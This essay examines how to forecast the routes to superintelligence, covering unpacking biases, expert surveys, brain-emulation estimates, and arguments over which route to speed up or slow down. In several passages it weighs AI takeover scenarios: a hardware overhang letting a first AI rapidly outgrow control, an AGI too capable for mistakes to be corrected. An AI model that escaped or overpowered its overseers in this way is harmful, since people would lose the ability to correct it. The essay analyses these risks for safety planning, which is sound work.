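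Splitting one branch into two led people to give it a larger total share, while adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. This suggests that the number of main routes a forecaster lists matters more than how much they write under each. A forecaster who lists neuromorphic AI separately from machine intelligence may give the two more total probability than they would give a single entry covering both, even if the definitions don't overlap.

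*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the lost cases. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree had left out nothing important. Mainly, the missing causes didn't come to mind, and unclear categories made the problem worse. Adding an entry for "something else" therefore only partly fixes an incomplete list of routes, because people will probably give that entry too little weight. Forecasters could try to name a few things that might belong there before they choose a number.

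### The unpacking effect

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like these with a theory in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, a description gets its probability from how much support (roughly, evidence that comes to mind) it has compared with the alternative:

$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

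Listing the parts of $A$ usually brings more evidence to mind, which raises $s(A)$ and the judged probability (the unpacking effect).

Suppose a forecaster assigns support of 6 to "machine intelligence comes first" and 2 to "some other route comes first" (these numbers are invented). The other routes then get a probability of 2/8, or 25%. If the forecaster replaces "some other route" with emulation (1), genetic enhancement (0.5), networks of people (1) and unknown routes (0.5), their support adds up to 3 and their combined probability rises to 3/9, or 33%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about any of them.

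Doctors do the same thing with patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities 69%, split between the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

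The patient was imaginary, so we can't tell which list led to better answers. The long list may well have helped by reminding doctors of diagnoses they might have forgotten, such as appendicitis. Another experiment by the same team shows more clearly how separate judgments go wrong. In it, 52 expert physicians each estimated the chance of one outcome for a man who had just had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate | Estimate after scaling the total to 100% |
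|---|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% | 9% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% | 16% |
| Lives one to ten years | 55% | 34% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% | 42% |
| Total | 164% | 100% (before rounding) |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%. Every group also overestimated its outcome compared with published figures. When the researchers offered only two possibilities, survival or death in hospital, the separate estimates from medical students added up to 99%. People neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply exaggerating whatever someone asks them about.

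Five specialists who each study one route to superintelligence are in much the same position as these physicians. If each estimates the chance that their own route will come first, the total may be far above 100%, and anyone who adds up the estimates can notice the error. If each instead estimates the chance that their route will succeed by 2060, the total can exceed 100% without any mistake, because more than one route could succeed by then. The same bias could inflate every estimate, and nobody could detect it from the sum. This is a good reason to ask which route will come first as well as when each will arrive.

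Scaling the answers down corrects the total, but it doesn't correct for one specialist exaggerating more than the others. Tversky and Koehler also found a smaller unpacking effect when people judged frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. A forecaster could therefore ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures emulation comes first. It is unclear whether that works for futures nobody can count.

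A 2006 poll of AI researchers may show the same effect. It was taken at a Dartmouth College conference on the field's fiftieth anniversary, and Müller and Bostrom (2016) published some of the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Only 19% of respondents thought machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years. But 49% of those who answered another question thought that within 50 years we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to make a machine simulation of human thought. The second question describes one particular way of reaching the same goal, yet far more people found it plausible. Some of the difference is legitimate, because understanding how to build something doesn't mean that anyone has built it, and "every aspect" is a demanding standard. But these reasons probably don't explain all 30 percentage points.

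### When splitting reduces error

People can also split a judgment into quantities that they estimate separately and then multiply. For example, they might estimate the cost of scanning a brain from its volume, the speed of a microscope and the price of the machine. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested this method in 1994 with 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. It improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about, but it often reduced accuracy for other problems.

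A simple model shows why. Suppose each of $k$ factors has a typical error of $e$ orders of magnitude and the errors are independent. The error in their product is then about $e\sqrt{k}$. If a direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 100 (two orders of magnitude), replacing it with four factors that are each wrong by a factor of 3 cuts the error to a factor of about 9. But if the direct guess would be wrong only by a factor of 3, replacing it with four factors that are each wrong by a factor of 2 raises the error to a factor of 4. (These error sizes are invented.)

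So splitting should help with questions such as how many chips an emulation needs, where an unaided guess could be wrong by a factor of a million. It is less likely to help with the probability of superintelligence by 2040, which must be between 0 and 100%. MacGregor and Armstrong's results therefore support detailed analysis within a route more than they support dividing an overall probability among several routes.

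Multiplying probabilities creates a different problem, because small underestimates compound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster divides emulation into eight necessary steps and gives each an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. The product is 17%, but if each step deserved 90%, it should be 43%. People easily underestimate the later steps. A project that has already solved seven hard problems probably has good people and plenty of money, so it deserves a higher chance on the eighth. Listing more routes tends to raise a forecast, while listing more steps within a route tends to lower it, so a forecaster who does both may get a sensible total only because the two errors cancel.

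Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes a closer test, in which experts on particular countries made real forecasts. After working through detailed scenarios, the experts often gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The exercise improved accuracy little, and it most harmed the forecasts of flexible thinkers, who could imagine many different outcomes. Later forecasting tournaments have tested training, teamwork and ways of combining answers. None seems to have randomly assigned people to forecast a technology either as a whole or route by route.

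### How far these tasks resemble this one

Forecasting superintelligence shares two problems with these tasks. The list of possibilities is open-ended and finishes with a vague "other", and the categories can be unclear. Expertise only partly protected the mechanics and doctors, and there is no obvious reason why AI researchers should do better, especially as many of them spend their careers on a single route.

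The largest difference is that mechanics have seen thousands of cars that wouldn't start and have usually learned the cause, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive. The mechanics could also have checked their estimates against repair records. Without such feedback, forecasters of superintelligence will probably be worse at noticing what is missing from a list, although they may be more suspicious of their first answer.

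People in these experiments also gave quick answers to questions they had never seen. A professional forecaster might spend weeks on a report and show it to critics who favour other routes. That should reduce the unpacking effect, though colleagues who share the forecaster's blind spots won't help much.

Moreover, progress in AI could bring emulation forward by decades, whereas repairing a car's battery doesn't make its ignition more likely to fail. The experiments therefore show how people respond to lists, but not how well they judge the effects of one route on another, which matters at least as much here.

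### Vinge's two judgments

In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route to it than pure AI.

As of December 2026, Vinge's dates look good. The singularity did not happen before 2005, and there are still four years left. AI has proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, but people still lead most of the research that makes AI better, so the singularity in Vinge's sense has not happened. It could plausibly happen by 2030, but it could also take much longer. Vinge deserves less credit for predicting, in the same essay, greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

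The judgment about amplification looks wrong. Standalone software has advanced much further than brain implants or better-organised groups of people. Vinge suggested that even a low-rate link to the brain, carrying 100 bits per second, would greatly help stroke patients. More than thirty years later, Neuralink's first patient reached about 8 bits per second controlling a cursor. The best speech implants allow about half the speed of normal conversation, or perhaps 20 bits per second.

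His argument had seemed reasonable, since improving a mind that evolution has already built should be easier than working out how the human mind works and building a machine to match it. But developers of large language models didn't need that understanding. They trained networks on an enormous amount of human writing, and the networks learned much of what people know. AI therefore benefited more than amplification did from what evolution and culture had already produced.

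Vinge could still defend part of the prediction, since Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a partnership close to the kind he had in mind. But most of the improvement in that kind of partnership since 1993 has come from the software.

Vinge's mistake about the route did not affect his dates, because he based them on the trend in computer hardware. Dating computers, networks, interfaces and biology separately might have made his forecast worse, since he would presumably have put interfaces ahead of AI. But a funder who wanted superhuman intelligence as early as possible and followed Vinge's advice in 1993 would have spent money on the slower route.

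### The conference poll of 2011

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled people at a conference on machine intelligence and collected 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050.

The poll also asked how closely the first such machine would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, 12 expected a machine substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected a completely artificial one. The researchers point out that this result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

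That doesn't mean the participants considered the three equally likely. With only 32 answers, even a split of 6, 10 and 16 would not have been significantly different from an even split by the usual statistical test. Each person also circled one option instead of giving probabilities. If all 32 had given emulation a 30% chance and a completely artificial machine 40%, nobody would have circled emulation.

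Emulation now looks like a poor choice, but if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, it would still be hard to say which of the other two groups had been right. Today's models are neural networks. Their basic idea came from the brain, but they then developed largely through engineering, so people would disagree about whether to call them "substantially inspired by biology" or "completely artificial". Forecasting by route is much less useful if nobody can tell afterwards which forecast was right.

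Respondents were also asked for a milestone that would mean human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away. Eight of the 24 written answers mentioned emulation, usually of a mammal such as a dog or monkey. None of those emulations exists. One of the eight also mentioned AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, and someone else suggested an AI that wins a formal debate. Separate signs for each route are useful only if forecasters watch all of them. People who watched only for an emulated monkey, for example, would have concluded in 2026 that human-level AI was still far off.

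### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom sent a larger survey to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies from 549 people. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a system would exist by 2040.

Before asking about dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute most, and let people pick as many as they liked from a list.

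| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Some method that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets have since become the basis of nearly all leading AI systems. Well under half of the respondents chose each one, so most chose only some of them or none. Some early evidence was available, because a neural network had won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin shortly before the first invitations went out. The question let respondents choose several contributors, and cognitive science may yet matter, so it would be unfair to call their answers wrong. Still, a funder who followed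 the ranking would have put neural networks fourth.

Support for emulation ranged from 46% among respondents from two conferences on artificial general intelligence to none among the most cited AI authors. Bostrom's institute at Oxford hosted the conferences and had published the best-known plan for emulation, so they may have attracted people who took the idea seriously. The 72 conference respondents made up a large part of the sample, which raised emulation's overall score.

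They had suspected that people who favoured different approaches might expect different dates. Someone who thinks an AI needs a body, for instance, might expect a longer wait. But they found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

The survey can't show that thinking about routes makes no difference to a forecast. Respondents chose which approaches might contribute, but had no way to give a separate date for each. Someone who chose neural networks, hardware and emulation gave one date that had to cover all three. A third of the respondents chose a method that nobody knows yet, and it is hard to see why that would make a date earlier or later.

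The dates also varied so much that a large difference could have gone unnoticed. Their standard deviation was 153 years, because a few people gave answers many centuries away. If we compare the average date among the roughly 49 people who chose emulation with the average among the other 121, the standard error of the difference is about

$$153 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{49} + \tfrac{1}{121}} \approx 26 \text{ years}.$$

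The averages would have to differ by about 50 years to give a clear result, so finding no correlation is weak evidence that none exists. A method less sensitive to extreme answers would be better at detecting a difference.

The survey does show that knowing someone's favourite approaches would not have helped much in guessing the date they predicted. Most people may have started from a general sense of how fast the field was moving and then chosen approaches to fit it. Or they may have based the date on something all the approaches share, as Vinge did with hardware. In either case, asking these people about routes would be less useful, at least for forecasting an overall date.

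Experts now seem to distinguish the routes much more sharply than the conference participants did in 2011. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about machines with subjective experience, summarises its respondents' reasons. Machine learning systems already exist, while knowledge of how to build neuromorphic ones is very limited. Emulation projects have a poor record, and one respondent pointed to the European Human Brain Project's failure to meet its ambitious goals. The summary adds that a route that takes longer is exposed to the risk of a global catastrophe for longer, which lowers its chance of coming first, an effect that a single forecast would miss.

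This could mean that experts have learned from events, or that machine learning is so prominent in 2025 that the other routes no longer come to mind, like the missing branches of the fault tree. An outsider can't tell which from the answers alone.

### The origin of the 2064 estimate

Forecasts for emulation should show what separate analysis can achieve, since researchers have divided that route into components more carefully than any other. The best-known figure is a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. It almost certainly comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, which gives 2064 as the median, although Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom.

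The roadmap, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead estimated the earliest year in which a project could afford enough computing power, depending on how much biological detail an emulation needs. For a model of the electrical behaviour of neurons, a $1 million computer would be fast enough in 2033 based on the trend for supercomputers, or in 2068 based on the trend for ordinary computers. The roadmap's rough conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail is enough. These dates are for hardware under stated assumptions, and the roadmap gave no probability that anyone would have built an emulation by then.

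The mistaken attribution makes the figure look older and more widely endorsed than it is. The roadmap grew out of a workshop of specialists, but Sandberg describes the inputs to the later model as his own guesses. Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' review, and the team says the drafts sometimes cited the wrong version of a paper. People make this kind of mistake too. Someone who saw the figure only in the review would have had no reason to doubt it.

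The usual wording also omits that the 50% chance of emulation by 2064 in Sandberg's model assumes emulation eventually arrives. In 20% of the model's simulated futures, computers never become good enough. Including those futures lowers the chance by 2064 to 0.8 × 50% = 40% and moves the overall median to about 2072. The condition matters even more in other versions of the model.

| Assumption about computing power | Median if emulation arrives | Futures in which hardware is never good enough | Chance by the median date, counting those futures |
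|---|---|---|---|
| Older data, growth levels off | 2059 | 51% | About 25% |
| Newer data, growth levels off | 2064 | 20% | 40% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | None | 50% |

With the older data, the overall chance of emulation never reaches 50%, although the published median is the earliest of the three. Someone who compared only the medians would think that version was the most optimistic.

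In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the version with the 2059 median because he found it wildly implausible that computing would soon permanently stop getting cheaper, or that the money available for such a project would never grow. The objection seems right, but the version with no limit on growth gives a much later date because its curve follows the slow long-run trend in computing and misses the speedup after 2000. The choice of curve alone moves the median by half a century, and careful work on the other components can't make up for that.

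Dividing the route into components didn't produce agreement about the bottleneck either. In Sandberg's main model, hardware arrived last in most of the successful futures. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, divided the problem into scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings. They considered tiny probes for recording inside a living brain one of the two greatest uncertainties, but still thought emulation by 2063 was the most likely outcome.

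The forecasts for the 2060s can't be checked yet, but part of the roadmap can. It estimated that a project with $1 billion could get the same hardware about 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, which would have been around 2022. That hardware must perform $10^{22}$ calculations per second. An H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$ at the precision used for AI, so the project would need 10 million of them, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a quarter of the world's projected AI computing power at the end of 2026. The supercomputer trend was therefore far too optimistic. The slower trend gives 2049 for the same project and could still be right.

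The 2008 roadmap also identified no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Computers were already fast enough, yet nobody has emulated even a worm, mostly because researchers don't know enough about how its neurons behave. The roadmap had named computing power and funding for large scanning facilities as the most likely constraints on large emulations. There were decades of data on hardware but nothing comparable for neuroscience. Forecasters who split a route into parts may focus most on the part that is easiest to measure.

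### The experiment that nobody has run

No study has yet compared forecasts of superintelligence made as a whole with forecasts made route by route and then checked which were more accurate. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked about approaches first, partly because they hoped this would make people think harder and predict better. But everyone got the questions in the same order, so the survey can't show whether thinking about approaches changed the dates people gave. Asking half of the respondents for a date first would have tested this.

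A proper experiment would randomly assign forecasters to give either one overall probability or a probability for each route, with the same evidence and time. A third group could estimate the routes separately and also judge how progress on one would affect the others. If the second group did worse than the first and the third did better, the problem would be how people combine the routes, not that they list them.

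Such an experiment would have to score forecasts before superintelligence arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for testing people's accuracy. Researchers could use smaller goals that several technologies might reach within a year or two, such as a device that lets a paralysed person speak at 120 words per minute, with or without surgery. They would need many such questions, because one surprising breakthrough could make either method look good. They could also ask an AI trained only on text from before 2012 to forecast the following decade using both methods. The AI wouldn't have seen the outcomes, but a method that improves an AI's forecasts might not improve people's.

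Even a large experiment might miss the main benefit of separate analysis, which is better forecasts of what would happen after a long halt on AI. Those forecasts can be checked only if a halt takes place.

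## Deciding which route to speed up or slow down

A funder or a government may only need to know which route it would like to come first and whether it can change the order, not when each route will arrive. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) describes the general idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that make us safer. Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper.

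Someone who would rather see emulated people than superintelligent software could fund brain scanning, lobby for limits on AI training, or do both. Whether either is wise depends on how dangerous each route is, and on how much of the money meant for one route ends up helping another.

### The objection that technologies arrive anyway

*Technological completion conjecture*, an online reference entry, describes Bostrom's hypothesis that people will eventually develop every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that research does not stop. If that is true, trying to hold a technology back may look pointless. Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban on the singularity would fail even if every government feared it, because automation gives such large economic and military advantages that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first.

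Bostrom's conjecture leaves plenty of room to change the order in which technologies arrive, because "eventually" could mean ten years or a thousand. People had wheels and luggage for thousands of years before wheeled suitcases caught on in the 1970s. If a dangerous technology and its safeguard are both certain to arrive, it is much better to have the safeguard five years before the technology than five years after. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, similarly thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

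Vinge's argument is harder to answer, because competition also affects when a technology arrives, and nobody was competing to build the first wheeled suitcase. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an online post, one researcher doubts that anyone could stop basic AI research everywhere. The researcher says that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal all over the world, and that the United States once tried and failed to control exports of an algorithm. The post's author replies that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could still delay AI considerably, though not forever.

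They may both be right, about different kinds of research. Large training runs need data centres that inspectors can find, whereas a new theory of learning may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Governments could therefore probably slow scaling for some years, but would find it much harder to stop the ideas behind a paradigm shift.

Eth argues that speeding up a safeguard is usually better than slowing down a risk. Fewer people work on safeguards, so each extra person makes a larger difference. Companies with money at stake will resist any attempt to slow them down, and may come to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmism. If the careful researchers are the only ones who agree to stop, the careless ones will take the lead.

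Speeding up one route rather than slowing another is good advice for a charity, which can't noticeably slow an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year but could become one of the largest funders of a small field. It is weaker advice for a government that controls access to chips or electricity, because a law would bind careful and careless companies alike.

### Progress on one route that helps another

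A funder can seldom speed up only one route, so it needs to know where the spillovers go.

| Progress on | Helps | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Emulation | Strong: software already traces neurons, and large wiring diagrams depend on it |
| AI | The collective route | Strong: AI agents do most of the work in the largest groups |
| AI | Implants and genetic enhancement | Good for decoding brain signals; otherwise mostly predictions |
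| Emulation research | Neuromorphic AI | Plausible, with few past examples |
| Human ability | AI | Plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the effect would take decades |

The best-supported spillovers all run from AI to other routes. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who map brain wiring, argue that AI will drive much of their field's further progress, partly by enabling better simulations of neural circuits. A funder who speeds up AI therefore also speeds up emulation, though not by enough for emulation to come first.

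Bostrom expected emulation research to spill over into neuromorphic AI, and this spillover matters most to the debate about emulation. The historical evidence for it is only modest, because most of the advances behind language models came from engineering and mathematics.

That record may be a poor guide, since neuroscientists haven't yet worked out how the brain learns and so have had little to pass on. If they did, some companies would be ready to use it. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a firm that wants to build brain-inspired models that need far less power than large language models. The round is five times what Schons thinks is needed to turn research on small brains into an industrial pipeline. This shows that investors want such ideas, but it doesn't show that any useful ones exist yet.

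Hardware is a shared input rather than a route. *Superintelligence 27*, part of the reading-group guide, summarises why Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad. Faster progress brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it by brute force without understanding it. It can also create a "hardware overhang", spare computing power that the first AI could use at once to grow much more capable. It also gives small projects, which are less likely to be careful, a better chance of winning. Eth sees one advantage in plentiful hardware. It favours emulation over neuromorphic AI, because an emulation has to simulate far more detail.

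### Bostrom on promoting emulation

People have suggested three reasons why emulation might be a safer first step than AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom found problems with each.

We know how human minds behave, but we know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. Engineers, by contrast, can design an AI to be easy to understand.

Second, an emulation would inherit human values if it were accurate enough. But emulations might be able to do profitable work before they were that accurate, and humans often treat one another badly anyway.

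Third, the transition might be slower, which would give people more time to respond. Bostrom thought it unclear why it would be slower. He also worried that a slow transition would leave several competing powers instead of one that could keep order. However, the hardware estimates for emulation suggest a slow start. If each emulated person needs 20,000 chips, a company can't suddenly run a million emulations.

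Even if all three advantages were real, emulation would not remove the danger from AI. An AI that doesn't copy the brain need not share its limits, so people or emulations would probably go on to build one more powerful than any emulation. A world that gets emulation first therefore has to survive two transitions, while a world that gets superintelligent AI first may have to survive only one, because an AI that turned out well could manage the arrival of emulations.

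The first transition might make the second safer. By then there would be many fast emulations, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over everyone else. Its controllers would be closer to it in ability, and might be smarter than any human today. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

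Invented numbers show how much safer the second transition has to be. Suppose that going straight to superintelligent AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, that the arrival of emulation carries a 10% risk, and that AI built after emulation carries a risk of $x$. Going straight to AI gives a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the two paths are equally safe when

$$0.90 \times (1 - x) = 0.70,$$

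which gives $x$ = 22%. Emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by more than a quarter just to make up for the danger they added.

Now suppose that a push for emulation has a 50% chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, with a 40% risk of catastrophe. The paths are then equally safe when

$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.90 \times (1 - x) = 0.70,$$

which gives $x$ = 11%. The emulations would have to remove nearly two thirds of the original risk.

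| Chance that the push produces neuromorphic AI instead | The later AI risk must fall below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 67% | 0% |

If the chance of neuromorphic AI is above two thirds, the push makes things worse even if emulations could make later AI perfectly safe.

A third possibility is that the push changes nothing and ordinary AI arrives first anyway. This doesn't affect the break-even points, because the risk in that case is 30% with or without the push. But it reduces the good or harm the push could do. If ordinary AI comes first in 98 cases out of 100 despite the push, the push can affect the risk only in the other two.

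The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the direct risk were 60%, the later risk would only have to fall below 56% for emulation to be safer. If the direct risk were 10%, even eliminating the later risk would not make emulation safer, because emulation itself carries a 10% risk. This fits Bostrom's first condition for promoting emulation, which is pessimism about people's ability to control AI without help. The case for emulation is also stronger for someone who worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world with several competing powers, and who wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

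Bostrom's remaining condition is that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, presumably because promoting emulation could change which comes first only if the two were close. AGI now looks likely to arrive well before human emulation, so under this condition, promoting emulation is hard to justify unless something slows AI development.

All of this assumes that avoiding catastrophe matters more than speed. Bostrom noted that anyone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to want advanced technology sooner, because it might save those people from dying of old age.

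### Why Eth prefers emulation first

Eth and Bostrom agree that neuromorphic AGI is the least safe of the three kinds that Eth compares. It would lack a copied person's values, and it would be nearly as messy as a brain, which would make it hard to give it values that we choose. As designs become more like the brain, safety falls at first because they get messier, then rises steeply once the copy is close enough to include human values.

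Eth considers emulation safer than de novo AGI, but reads Bostrom as leaning the other way because of the second transition. Part of Eth's case is that errors in an emulation would be less dangerous. The brain tolerates small faults, and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in a human mind. Even a malicious emulation would start at about human level, and none of the billions of people who have lived at that level has taken over the world. The brain's tangled structure would also make rapid self-improvement difficult. A de novo AGI might be far more capable than any person from the start, leaving no time to correct a mistake.

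The rest of Eth's case concerns the second transition. People would probably choose to upload someone unusually capable and decent, who could then work on making AI safe. Emulations could also give an AI much more feedback about human values than biological people could in the same time. Eth argues that if even a team of such emulations could not build a safe AI, ordinary people would be less likely to manage it.

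Developments since 2017 have weakened some of these points. Eth thought it would be extremely hard to explain a value such as fairness to a machine, but language models have learned a lot about human values from human writing. This doesn't guarantee that they will act on those values. Eth also relied on Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. At the fivefold speed that seems possible on current chips, an emulated safety team would get five years of thinking time per year instead of a thousand.

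The choice of who gets uploaded may also turn out badly. Eth acknowledges that once emulations are cheap, employers will copy the most profitable workers, who may not be the kindest. Hanson expected these workers to be careful, patient and law-abiding, which would help, but he also expected fierce economic competition, which could push firms to skip precautions.

Eth recommends funding nanoscale neural probes, even though they would help neuromorphic AI as well as emulation. The argument depends on which routes would arrive at close to the same time. Suppose, with invented dates, that neuromorphic AGI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2062. If probes bring emulation forward by three years more than they bring neuromorphic AGI, emulation arrives before neuromorphic AGI. If probes also let neuromorphic AGI gain three years on de novo AGI, but de novo AGI was ten years ahead, de novo AGI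 would still arrive first. The argument is sound if the real dates follow this pattern. However, if emulation research produces useful partial results long before it produces an emulated person, neuromorphic AI may also be too far ahead of emulation for probes to change the order.

### The dispute over emulation research

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research is likely to do harm on balance, because hard projects often stall partway and partial success could do harm without bringing the benefits of a true human emulation. The post accepts that a true emulation would be very valuable, since an emulated person could become more capable while keeping human values. But it argues that any project that got that far would first have learned to reproduce some of the brain's powerful abilities without the rest of the person. AI companies could then train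 those partial results into something capable and much less human. A secret project could in principle withhold its partial results, but many people would have to stay quiet for many years.

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives a much less alarming estimate, that a $100 million investment would bring AI forward by a little less than a day. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.2% of a year. More extreme assumptions give a range of about five hours to four days.

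The two positions are compatible. The memo estimates an average effect, which can be small even when a large effect is possible. If a $100 million project had a 0.2% chance (an invented figure) of finding an idea that brought AGI forward by a year, the average effect would still be less than a day. The post is about projects that directly seek the brain's most powerful methods, which are more likely than typical neuroscience to find such an idea. The memo's average therefore probably understates the risk from a project designed to discover how the brain learns.

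A day of acceleration can also outweigh a small benefit. The memo estimates that the same $100 million, spent before AGI, would bring emulation forward by only about nine days once AGI exists. Those nine days matter mainly if emulation is useful and a moratorium is in force, which the memo gives a 1% chance, so the expected gain is about a tenth of a day. On these figures, a day gained in that case would have to be worth eight or nine times as much as a day of extra preparation for AI to justify the spending.

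The commenter who doubted that anyone could stop AI research agrees with the post about projects that aim at a whole emulation, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. In this commenter's view, the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, and understanding it would help people build dangerous AI. A wiring diagram would reveal little about that method because it mostly records what a particular brain has already learned. Smaller studies have also already examined typical pieces of cortex closely.

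The other part lies deeper, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains a few thousand groups of neurons that produce basic drives such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. Researchers describe about ten of these groups in detail each year, a pace at which finishing would take several centuries. A complete map would show them which groups to study first. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne similarly argue to policymakers that existing maps leave out most of the deep structures involved in reward, self-control and sociability, and that these structures could suggest better goals to train into AI systems. Current training relies heavily on people rating a model's answers, which may change its behaviour without changing its goals.

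The post's author is unconvinced, mostly because of past experience. Researchers have often said that their work would help safety much more than it would speed up AI, and funders who believed them got bad results. The author compares choosing among such projects to buying a used car, where there may be a good one on the lot but the buyer can't tell which. The commenter replies that this is a reason for suspicion, but that people still have to examine each argument, because refusing any risk would rule out almost all research on controlling AI.

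The argument that wiring diagrams do little harm seems fairly strong. The worm's diagram has not been enough to emulate even the worm, so a diagram alone is unlikely to give AI companies a working learning method. The benefit is less certain, since nobody has yet turned a circuit for a human drive into a training method that makes an AI behave better. Still, a funder could reasonably pay to map the deep brain but not for research on how the cortex learns, whereas a single budget for "emulation" would cover both.

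### Whether cleverer people would make AI safer

Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be an indirect one, in which people first enhance their own minds. Benson-Tilsen sets out the case for this path in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification).

The case starts with the reversal test, a thought experiment that Bostrom helped to develop. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would also be a strange coincidence if our present level of intelligence happened to be the safest one. So a higher level would probably be safer.

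Benson-Tilsen argues more specifically that it takes much more understanding to build an AI that helps people than one that harms them, just as it is harder to get useful power from a reactor than to make it melt down. People may also have only one chance with superintelligence, so they would have to work out the theory beforehand instead of learning by trial and error. In Benson-Tilsen's view, more geniuses would help with both problems. If they also cured diseases and made everyone richer, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. AI researchers who could foresee the consequences of their work more clearly might also refuse to continue.

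In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen published the opposing case, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, but warned that not all of its arguments reflect his own views. One reply to the reversal test is that our laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so even an improvement in ability could disrupt them. A more worrying argument is that greater intelligence would speed up some activities much more than others. Basic AI research depends heavily on difficult new ideas, whereas regulation depends on persuasion and negotiation, which take time however clever the negotiators are.

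Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI is 15 years away, a method for controlling it is 20 years away, and an effective treaty is 12 years away. The treaty arrives in time. If cleverer researchers double the speed of all technical work, dangerous AI arrives in 7.5 years and the control method in 10, but the treaty still takes 12. Everyone is worse off, even though AI safety research has gone twice as fast, because dangerous AI now arrives before either the control method or the treaty.

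It may also be too optimistic to assume that safety research would double in speed. Work on AI capabilities offers many experiments to run in parallel, so it can use large numbers of fairly clever people. Research on controlling a mind more capable than ours has fewer useful experiments and may depend on a handful of exceptional thinkers. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that millions of people already have very high IQs, yet almost none of them work on reducing AI risk. That is some evidence that high intelligence doesn't reliably bring good judgment about what to work on.

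Benson-Tilsen usually answers that these are also hard problems. If society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, somebody has to find out why and fix it, and that takes intelligence too. This is a good reason to value intelligence in the long run, but it doesn't show that the solutions would come before the harm.

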